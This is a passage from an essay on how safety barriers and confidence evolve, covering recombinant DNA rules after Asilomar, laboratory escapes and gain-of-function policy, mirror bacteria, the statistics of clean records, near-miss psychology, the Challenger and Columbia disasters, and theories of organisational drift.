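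The two barriers were also fairly independent. Physical containment relies on people following procedures, and many early researchers were biochemists with little training in handling germs. But a spill or a forgotten glove would not make a crippled bacterium better able to survive outside the lab. The barriers could still fail together if, for example, a careless worker contaminated the flask with a hardy wild strain, which might then pick up the plasmid.

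The disabled bacterium made agreement easier because it gave cautious scientists a barrier that did not depend on good behaviour and let impatient ones work without the most expensive laboratories, of which there were very few. Berg and colleagues explicitly accepted that proven improvements in the bacteria could justify looser physical requirements, a kind of trade that the Atomic Energy Commission had refused General Electric. The biologists did insist on rigorous tests before anyone relied on a disabled strain.

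### From strict rules to few rules

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules straight after the conference, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). Scientists who broke them could lose their funding. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, and most companies chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

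The first major evidence for relaxing the containment rules concerned K-12. Two British researchers had already presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In June 1977, specialists in intestinal disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that recombinant DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. A bacterium needs a combination of many traits to cause an epidemic, such as the ability to colonise the gut and to spread between people, and K-12 lacks most of them.

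Virologists meeting in Ascot, England, in January 1978 considered the other main fear and judged that viral DNA inside K-12 was generally no more dangerous than the virus it came from, and often much less so. NIH included most of their recommendations in its revised guidelines of December 1978, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate. The revision also suggested moving the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions.

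NIH also tested the hazard directly. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into disabled *E. coli*. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Injecting mice with viral DNA copied in bacteria did infect some of them, but much less efficiently than the virus itself. Critics cited these infections as proof that the hazard was real, while NIH emphasised that it was much weaker than the hazard from the natural virus.

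The polyoma results appeared in March 1979, three months after NIH revised its rules, so other scientists could not check the full data before the change. The test was late partly because the rules required a maximum-containment laboratory for it. Fredrickson complains in his memoir that the Asilomar restrictions hampered the experiments that could have measured the risk. Restrictions could hamper such experiments in the same way for any technology that people contain before they understand it.

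The rules loosened quickly after that. From 1980 NIH let most work with K-12 proceed at the lowest level of physical containment, and it later exempted much of it altogether. Its advisory committee also began reviewing plans from companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly to grow recombinant bacteria in large volumes, which the Asilomar statement had treated as a special danger. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory research had proved generally safe by 1982 and the committee's original task was winding down.

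### Learning or complacency?

Scientists had several reasons besides the evidence to want looser rules. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors helped found Genentech in 1976, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Stanford had argued that a patent would help control how people used the technique, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. A laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH rules in the race to copy the insulin gene. European and American scientific bodies also worked together to relax the American guidelines.

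Susan Wright makes the most detailed case that power mattered more than evidence. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) examines the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. Her earlier book argues that much scientific uncertainty remained throughout, so the evidence alone could not have determined policy. Asilomar's organisers had treated the issue as a technical one for biomedical researchers to settle, and industry's influence grew as commercial products came closer. Britain's advisory group included trade union representatives for laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy until about 1978. Worries about international competition then helped bring the two policies back into alignment.

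Wright has also argued that supporters of the Falmouth conclusion applied it too broadly. It concerned epidemics caused by K-12, but a laboratory worker might still fall ill from a toxic product, or a plasmid might reach a hardier strain, without causing an epidemic. This criticism is stronger because many of those assessing the risk also wanted the research to continue. Rowe, for example, helped run the polyoma tests and sat on NIH's advisory committee.

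Even so, "complacency" describes these events poorly, because scientists kept checking whether containment worked. They fed bacteria to animals, asked specialists in gut infections to look for ways K-12 could become dangerous, and changed the rules step by step. The evidence was strongest for K-12, and NIH relaxed the rules most for that strain. Pressure probably affected how fast the rules changed and who had to prove their case.

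The early delays suggest that political pressure also slowed the relaxation of the rules. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revising them. Members of Congress were considering a new regulatory agency, and the health secretary was taking an active interest, so NIH may have had political reasons to move slowly. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to call for caution, was complaining that the rules were being relaxed too slowly.

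In 1980 and 1981, several Asilomar organisers proposed making the rules voluntary. NIH relaxed the rules further but kept them mandatory, which suggests that the scientists' wishes alone did not decide the outcome.

Walters, who had helped to run the system, estimates that Asilomar and the committee set the field back by two or three years at most. He gives no calculation, but his judgement is plausible because many experiments could continue under the rules while others waited.

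Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health. This strongly suggests that the original fears were exaggerated, at least for ordinary laboratory work. The scientists of 1975 did not have this record, so their caution may still have been reasonable. The record also doesn't show that the barriers prevented a disaster, because most of the organisms would probably have been harmless without them.

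### More high-containment laboratories

Research on natural pathogens is different because the danger is already known. By 1979 the CDC and NIH had set up the four biosafety levels, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Laboratories at the two highest levels have since multiplied, especially after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001. The US Government Accountability Office found that the number of BSL-3 laboratories registered to handle the most closely regulated agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008.

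Global BioLabs, a mapping project run by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation in 2023 and another 18 planned or under construction, for a total of 69 in 27 countries. That total had been 59 two years earlier. No official worldwide register of BSL-3 laboratories exists, but they probably number in the thousands.

Fear of bioterrorism and new epidemics drove much of this growth, and governments built the laboratories because they wanted the research. Containment made it possible to do the work in or near cities, where many BSL-4 laboratories are. More laboratories mean more workers and more chances for mistakes, even if each laboratory is as safe as before.

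The best-documented escapes involved very different failures.

| Place and year | Agent | What went wrong | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, England, 1978 | Smallpox | Route of escape never settled | One death and one further infection |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Anthrax | A missing air filter at a military plant | At least 66 deaths |
| Beijing, 2004 | SARS | Researchers used virus they wrongly thought was dead | Nine infections, one death |
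| Pirbright, England, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth disease | Leaking drains at a site with laboratories and a vaccine plant | Outbreaks on several farms |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | *Brucella* bacteria | Out-of-date disinfectant at a vaccine factory | More than 10,000 infections |

Two of the five sites were plants that produced organisms in large quantities, which fits Asilomar's concern about volume. In Beijing and Lanzhou, a process meant to kill the organism failed. Workers wrongly believed it was dead, so they had little reason to use the other barriers.

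Defenders of maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratories are largely right that these have a strong record on human disease. No community outbreak has been confirmed to have started in one. Workers have been infected, though. A Russian scientist died in 2004 after pricking herself with a needle carrying Ebola, and a researcher in Taiwan caught SARS in a BSL-4 laboratory in 2003 while cleaning up spilled waste. Neither is known to have infected anyone else. The record is weaker if animal diseases are included, because the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain was traced to the Pirbright site, which operated at the country's highest containment level for animal pathogens.

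Incident reports show how barriers fail, but they are a poor guide to how often. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues reviewed published reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 laboratory-acquired infections and 16 escapes. Nobody knows how many hours of work these came from, or how many incidents went unpublished. Many countries do not require laboratories to report accidents publicly, so a country with few reports may have safe laboratories or laboratories that don't disclose their accidents. A rise in reports may likewise come from better reporting. Counts also mix harmless spills with events that could have started an epidemic.

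The origin of Covid-19 leaves an even larger gap. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the pandemic started with an infected animal or with research in Wuhan. If it started in a laboratory, it caused more harm than any other escape on record. Wuhan has a BSL-4 laboratory, but scientists there did much of their work on bat coronaviruses at BSL-2 and BSL-3. The dispute is therefore partly about whether they chose the right level of containment, which a strong safety record at BSL-4 cannot resolve.

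### Bird flu and the containment argument

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu, or a virus carrying one of its key genes, spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch and pass on flu much as people do. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Such work is often called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

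An American advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out key details, then reversed its recommendation in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. Flu researchers had agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. They ended it in January 2013 for countries that had decided on their safety conditions.

The researchers argued that the work should proceed because it could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and because enhanced BSL-3 laboratories could contain the altered ones. These laboratories had filtered exhaust air, sealed cabinets and breathing protection, and Fouchier's team had access to vaccines and antiviral drugs. Critics asked why a virus that might cause a pandemic did not need BSL-4, which Canada required for it. Supporters replied that this requirement would exclude many good flu laboratories,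 which had no BSL-4 facility. Requiring BSL-4 would therefore have made the research safer but reduced how much could be done.

The two sides later estimated the risk. Public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year's work in one laboratory had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They based this on past infection rates in American BSL-3 laboratories and models of how flu spreads. Fouchier argued that this was far too high given his own laboratory's precautions, and calculated that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

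Fouchier got this tiny figure by multiplying together the protection he expected from several precautions, such as special cabinets, breathing equipment and vaccination. This calculation is valid only if the precautions fail independently. A worker who unknowingly takes home live virus in a sample marked as dead would bypass several at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is also weak, because it comes from a small number of actual infections in laboratories that handled different pathogens and often took fewer precautions. The gap between the estimates, like the one between General Electric and its regulators over the odds of a failed reactor shutdown, suggests that neither is reliable enough to decide the question.

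### Accidents, a funding pause and a new order

Three discoveries in 2014 weakened trust in American laboratories. In June the CDC found that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax that laboratory workers thought they had killed. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s on the NIH campus. The CDC then disclosed that it had accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Nobody is known to have become ill.

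In October the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or more easily spread. None of the three accidents had involved such an experiment, but they showed that even leading government laboratories could lose track of what they were handling. The quick slowdown suggests that trust in containment had been supporting the work. But officials also had to react to public alarm, and the H5N1 dispute had already made this research controversial. NIH resumed funding in December 2017 under a new system of case-by-case review.

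The Covid-19 pandemic made policy stricter again. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding what he called dangerous gain-of-function research until his administration had a replacement policy. He also ended federal funding for this research in countries such as China and Iran. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis, and several scientists complained that the order's definition was too vague for them to know what work they could do.

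The order gave the White House science office 120 days to produce the replacement, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. NIH has also begun to overhaul its wider biosafety rules, including the guidelines that date from 1976. Under the older approach, a better laboratory could make a risky experiment acceptable. Under the 2025 order, permission depends more on the type of experiment and the country where it happens, and less on containment.

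### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. Proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Chemists can already make some mirror proteins and pieces of mirror DNA, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror cell, and researchers think making one would take at least a decade.

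In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria should not be made unless there was strong evidence that they would not be extremely dangerous. Several of them had hoped to make mirror cells. In an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages, they explained that immune systems often recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to respond to mirror-image molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them. A mirror bacterium that could live on nutrients with no left or right form might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

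The group considered the same two barriers as the Asilomar scientists, physical and biological containment, and found both inadequate. People make mistakes in even the best laboratories, and one escape might be irreversible. A disabled mirror bacterium would be safer at first, but anyone who had one could try to restore what its designers had removed, or use the published method to build a hardier one. The Asilomar scientists had mostly considered accidents, but biological containment could not protect against deliberate misuse.

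Their reasoning also fits the formula for expected harm. If the loss from an escape could be almost unlimited, even a very small chance that both barriers fail might be unacceptable. The scientists in 1975 stood to gain large, immediate benefits, and they could test a disabled strain before relying on it. A mirror cell offers few benefits that mirror molecules alone could not provide, so much less is lost by not making one. Researchers had also not yet built careers or companies around such cells, which made restraint easier.

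Some scientists doubt that a mirror bacterium would grow well in a world where most food has the wrong handedness, or that it would evade every immune defence. They also fear that restrictions could spread to harmless research on mirror molecules. Participants at meetings in 2025, including one that marked Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, widely supported not making mirror organisms but agreed less on where research should stop. One proposed stopping point is the mirror ribosome, which would let a cell make its own mirror proteins. Chemists want it because it could produce mirror drugs cheaply, while others see it as the step that would make a living mirror cell feasible.

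## How uneventful years raise confidence

The hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments that Berg cites, none with a documented hazard, are strong evidence of safety. By the statistical rule of three, even 100 million harmless experiments would put the chance of harm per experiment below about 1 in 33 million. Most hazardous technologies have far shorter records, yet people often find those records just as reassuring.

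### What a clean record can prove

Suppose every trial has the same chance p of failing, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

**95 percent upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n**

The approximation is called the rule of three. The reference article *Rule of three (statistics)* gives the example that if 300 parachutes all open when tested, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such parachutes will fail. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

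The US space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch in January 1986. For the chance of disaster on each flight, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of 12.5 percent, and the exact formula gives 11.7 percent. The record was therefore compatible with losing more than one flight in nine.

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, according to the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman points out that at those odds NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Supporting that figure from flight experience alone would take about 300,000 flights without a loss. Working engineers gave estimates closer to 1 in 100. If the engineers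 were right, NASA still had a 79 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should have been only 56 percent confident in the managers' figure after 24 safe flights.

The upper bound is not a best estimate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it as one to be cautious may backfire. For example, an engineer who assumes the worst about a new valve may keep an old one that is more dangerous. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the clean record with whatever else people know, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting answers. For 24 flights without a failure, two common ones give estimated failure rates of 3.8 and 2 percent.

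The history of other rockets is a better starting point for estimating the risk. Feynman reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, and he thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable figure for mature designs. Each shuttle had two solid boosters, so 24 flights meant 48 firings. If an analyst gave the 1-in-50 estimate as much weight as 50 firings, 48 firings without a failure would reduce it to about 1 in 98 per booster, or 1 in 49 per flight. That is half the risk estimated before the flights, but still about 2,000 times the managers' figure.

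### Barriers that nothing has tested

Containment is even harder to judge from a clean record, because an accident reaches the last barrier only after the earlier ones fail. Suppose 100 plants run for 20 years without a release. Those 2,000 plant-years put the chance of a release below about 0.15 percent per plant each year. But if only two accidents reached the containment in that time and it held both times, its chance of failing in the next one could still be as high as 78 percent. If there were no accidents, even a containment that would fail every time would have the same clean record.

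Preventing accidents leaves people with less evidence about how well containment works. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts three significant accidents in more than 18,500 reactor-years of commercial operation. Chernobyl had no containment of the kind that surrounds Western reactors, so only the other two accidents tested one. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted and the containment held. At Fukushima in 2011, three cores largely melted and the containments let a considerable amount of radioactive material escape. The same tsunami had disabled cooling at all three reactors, so they do not count as three independent tests. The thousands of uneventful reactor-years mainly show that cores rarely melt.

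The World Nuclear Association also argues that molten fuel releases less radioactive material than experts once assumed. If so, a containment failure would do less harm, but would be no less likely.

Operators can learn something about a barrier without an accident. They periodically fill a containment building with air at about five times atmospheric pressure and measure how much leaks out. The test can reveal a bad seal, but it doesn't reproduce a hydrogen explosion or the heat of a molten core.

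### Learning about rare losses

People who read the odds of a rare loss tend to treat it differently from people who learn about it by trial and error. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested this on 100 students in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Half read a description of each gamble. The others pressed buttons to see sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, before choosing. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss, so choosing it was like taking a reasonable precaution. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who sampled.

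The samplers typically drew about 15 times in total from the two options. A person who drew seven times from the risky option had a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss. Critics therefore argued that many samplers had correctly judged misleading evidence. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even after accounting for this sampling error. Either explanation leads an organisation with a short record to underestimate the risk of a rare loss.

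Confidence can also grow much faster than the evidence. When people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to choose the certain loss at first. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, they prefer the gamble, although five rounds are far too few to learn much about a one-in-20 event.

### Near misses that reassure and near misses that warn

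Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often treat a near miss as a success, although they should learn more from it than from a quiet year because it shows them part of an accident. Students and NASA employees and contractors read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who, under time pressure, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In the other two, the flaw caused trouble, and the position of the sun happened to save the mission in one and doom it in the other. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and the unlucky manager differently from both, although the manager made the same decisions in all three versions.

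In further experiments, participants ran a simulated operation in which their choices could damage a vehicle's wheels. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone data on past failures and gave some participants an extra paragraph about near misses. The participants who got the extra paragraph made riskier choices. They felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely, so they had not simply updated their estimate from new evidence.

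Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, adds that the second interpretation only makes people as cautious as those who had not heard about a near miss.

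People also became somewhat more cautious after near misses in a computer game. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 undergraduates chose a house in one of three villages for each of 400 rounds. One village was safe. In the other two, each house had a 0.9 percent chance of damage per round. Disasters in one were rare and hit 90 percent of its houses, while those in the other were common and hit 9 percent.

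| What happened | Rise in players moving house, rare large disasters | Rise in players moving house, common small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster hit the player's house | 53 points | 45 points |
| Disaster hit only neighbours' houses | 14 points | 8 points |
| Disaster hit another village | No significant change | No significant change |

Near misses made players slightly more cautious, by about 0.3 standard deviations, perhaps partly because the game showed the neighbours' blackened houses, which made the danger hard to overlook. The figures overstate caution, because many players moved to another house in the same village, where the risk was the same. Even after their first direct hit, only about a quarter moved to the safe village.

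Real evacuations provide some evidence that near misses don't make people complacent. In 1996, some South Carolina residents evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that this false alarm had only a minor effect on residents' decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

Organisations can learn from near misses too, if they know what to look for. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes an analysis of American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category and people knew that such events had caused accidents before. Developers of a new technology have few past accidents to learn these categories from.

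### Challenger

According to *The Challenger Accident*, a history from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, flight controllers thought the launch on January 28, 1986 looked normal. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters.

Each space shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. Hot gas eroded one of the first rings on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the designers had intended no erosion. The two rings were not independent barriers, because pressure inside the booster could bend the joint open. In 1982 NASA formally recognised that the backup might therefore fail to seal too.

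Engineers studied the erosion, concluded that the rings had enough margin, and recommended flying again. The damage kept returning and eventually worsened. In April 1985 gas burned through the first ring of a nozzle joint and began to erode the backup. NASA then formally restricted launches because of the joint, but waived the restriction for each later flight while engineers worked on a new design.

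Officials defended one decision to fly by saying that erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, which they called a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is extra strength in a part that works as intended. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed. Nobody understood the erosion well enough to know that it would not go three times as deep next time.

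The main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, had a similar history. NASA originally wanted two sample engines to run for twice the time it would allow in use. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the earliest running time at which inspectors had found one. It then counted only a broken blade as a failure and treated cracks as a maintenance problem. Feynman accepted that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly, but did not think anyone had established that. He also credited the engineers with real progress, as 13 of the 16 serious engine problems had occurred in the first half of the operating time.

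NASA was under pressure to fly more often. *The Space Shuttle Challenger Explosion in 1986* (Reiman, 2016) explains that the shuttle was meant to make access to space cheap and easy. NASA had made nine flights in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

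The engineers' charts left out the flights with no damage. They showed damaged rings on both cold and warm flights, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission included every flight and found damaged rings on all four launches with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If damage had been unrelated to temperature, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage. The commission chose its dividing line after the accident, but the pattern is still strong. Uneventful flights can therefore be valuable evidence when analysts compare them with the troubled ones.

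### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules. They reported the erosion, analysed it and discussed it in formal reviews, and Thiokol's own engineers had repeatedly judged the joint an acceptable risk. These findings led Vaughan to reject the simplest explanation, that managers knew the launch was dangerous and gambled to keep to the schedule, though she had begun with a similar view.

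Vaughan called the process normalization of deviance. A group sees something it didn't expect, studies it and decides it is acceptable. That decision then becomes the standard for judging the next anomaly. Each step can look reasonable to the people involved, even though the group ends up accepting damage it would have rejected at the start. The night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to argue against approvals they had been giving for years.

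Normalization of deviance, as Vaughan describes it, differs from risk compensation because the group has not knowingly accepted more danger in return for something it wants. It also differs from ordinary complacency because people still pay close attention but reinterpret what they see. Georgetown University uses the term more loosely for a Southwest Airlines crash in 2000, when pilots made a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before and ran through a fence at Burbank, California. In Vaughan's process, a group also examines the warning and officially accepts it.

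Her account explains the years of accepted erosion better than it explains the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers saw the danger that night, and a senior manager told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. That looks more like a decision under pressure than a shared misreading of the evidence. Slater and Pomeroy's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (2024) criticises explanations that rely on a single cause, such as normalization of deviance, and tries to trace the interactions among many parts of the system.

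### Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and it never caused another disaster. The shuttle then made 87 successful flights, a record still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch and damaged the heat shield.

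NASA's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could hit the shuttle. But investigators found that the tank had lost foam on more than 80 percent of the flights with usable pictures. NASA had come to treat the damage mainly as a maintenance problem between flights, as it had treated the cracked turbine blades. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters, and managers let the next flights go ahead. After foam struck Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them.

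NASA learned how to make a safer joint, but it failed to treat other recurring damage with the same suspicion. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) is therefore too sweeping in taking the accident as a sign that NASA had not learned from the past. Some near misses also never reached the people who could have learned from them. Peter Madsen, a business professor, examined problems on two decades of unmanned NASA flights and found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014).

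The shuttle programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39 percent. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, that chance would have been about one in a million.

### Trimming the margins

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken proposed a more general explanation in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). Engineers give new designs wide safety margins because they don't know exactly how much margin is needed. After repeated success, the margins start to look like waste, so the organisation trims them to save money or improve performance. Each success after a cut seems to justify another cut, and the organisation discovers the real limit only when something fails.

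Suppose an operation starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, and the organisation trims its safety margins after every success, raising the risk by 10 percent each time. By the 25th attempt the risk is almost ten times as high, but there is still a better than 90 percent chance that nothing has gone wrong. The chance of at least one failure passes 50 percent at the 45th attempt. With unchanged margins, that would take nearly 700 attempts. The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, so it can be too optimistic for an organisation that trims its margins after each success.

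Starbuck and Milliken based their argument on a disaster, which makes it hard to judge how common the process is. If an organisation removes an excessive safety margin and then stops cutting, it becomes more efficient and nobody investigates it.

Bridges seem to show the same process over a longer period. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that major failures had occurred about 30 years apart, each involving a different type of bridge.

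| Year | Bridge | Type | Years since the previous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Iron girder | |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Iron truss | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | 33 |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales | Steel box girder | 30 |

They argued that the first designers of a new type of bridge understand its weaknesses and proceed carefully. Later engineers make it longer, lighter or more slender, until an effect that was harmless in the early bridges becomes dangerous. At Tacoma Narrows, wind twisted a very slender deck until it collapsed. Thirty years is also roughly how long one generation of engineers takes to replace another.

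The five failures give only four intervals, but these are strikingly regular. If the first and last dates are fixed and the other three fall at random between them, the chance that every interval lasts at least 28 years is about 1 in 1,400. This calculation assumes that Sibly and Walker had no choice about which failures to include, but many other bridges collapsed in those years. Adding the Ashtabula bridge in Ohio, which fell in 1876, and the Silver Bridge in West Virginia, which fell in 1967, would create two intervals of only three years. There may be good engineering reasons to leave them out, but anyone who can choose five cases from a long list is much more likely to find a regular pattern.

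The pattern implied another major failure around 2000. The engineer Henry Petroski suggested that cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from cables attached directly to towers, might be next. People usually cite London's Millennium Bridge as that failure. The footbridge swayed so much when it opened in June 2000 that its owners closed it two days later, but it did not collapse, nobody was hurt, and it was a kind of suspension bridge rather than a cable-stayed one.

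The evidence for a 30-year cycle is therefore weak, although designers may still reduce safety margins after a long period of success. A better test would measure the margins in successive bridges of each type, including those still standing, and check whether the margins shrank before a major collapse and widened afterwards.

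## How safeguards decay when they seem secure

Trimming a safety margin is most dangerous when nobody can see how much of it is left. James Reason, a British psychologist, and Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, tried to explain why people who run well-protected systems often can't tell how much margin remains. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, added reasons why extra barriers sometimes make a system less safe.

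### Why production tends to win

Every hazardous business divides its money, equipment, staff and time between production and protection. The two goals are compatible in the long run, because an accident stops production, but they compete for resources in the short run. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, explains why managers usually favour production. They can be fairly sure that spending money on output will increase it, but chance plays such a large part in accidents that spending the same money on safety may make no visible difference for years. Managers also get quick, clear feedback on output, while feedback on safety is rare, mostly bad and often misleading.

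Spending on protection rises and falls in a cycle. After an accident, managers pay for more protection. Accidents become rare, and the protection seems to achieve nothing. Managers then move some staff or money back to production, where they see an immediate gain and no loss in safety. They can repeat this many times before the next accident. Even when bad news reaches them, James Reason notes, they may blame careless operators and point to all the safety devices they have installed.

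Reason calls the hidden weaknesses that build up in this way latent failures. They do no harm until something else triggers them. He cites an industry analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8 percent of these causes. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and the organisation.

In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) adds that miners and builders can see what might kill them, whereas layers of protection hide the hazard in a nuclear plant. He also describes the Royal Navy between the 1860s and the 1880s, when captains won promotion for gleaming ships, so crews filed and polished the watertight doors until they no longer kept water out.

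Goh, Love and colleagues (2012), in *Organizational Accidents*, applied a model of production and protection to a fatal rock fall in a Tasmanian mine. They found that a strong focus on production could set off a vicious cycle in which people judged risk less and less accurately. Putting more effort into protection could also eventually weaken it, as one would expect if quiet periods make people feel safer than they are.

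### Drift towards an unseen boundary

Reason's account is mainly about how managers divide resources. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how work can become unsafe without anyone making a decision about safety. He pictures work moving within a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the business fails, beyond another the staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the last the work is unsafe. People constantly try small changes, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods. Both pressures move the work towards the safety edge, though nobody intends this.

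Defence in depth hides a plant's drift towards an accident. In the undated paper *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen points out that people survive driving through Paris at rush hour because they see their mistakes immediately and correct them. In a plant with several barriers, a worker who disables one sees no effect. The risk of an accident also depends on what people in other departments have done to the other barriers.

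The British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, is one of Rasmussen's examples. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking, each trying to save time or money in their own area. None of them could see the combined effect. The ship then left harbour with its bow doors open. Rasmussen argues that in such cases, preventing the final mistake would only have delayed the accident until something else triggered it.

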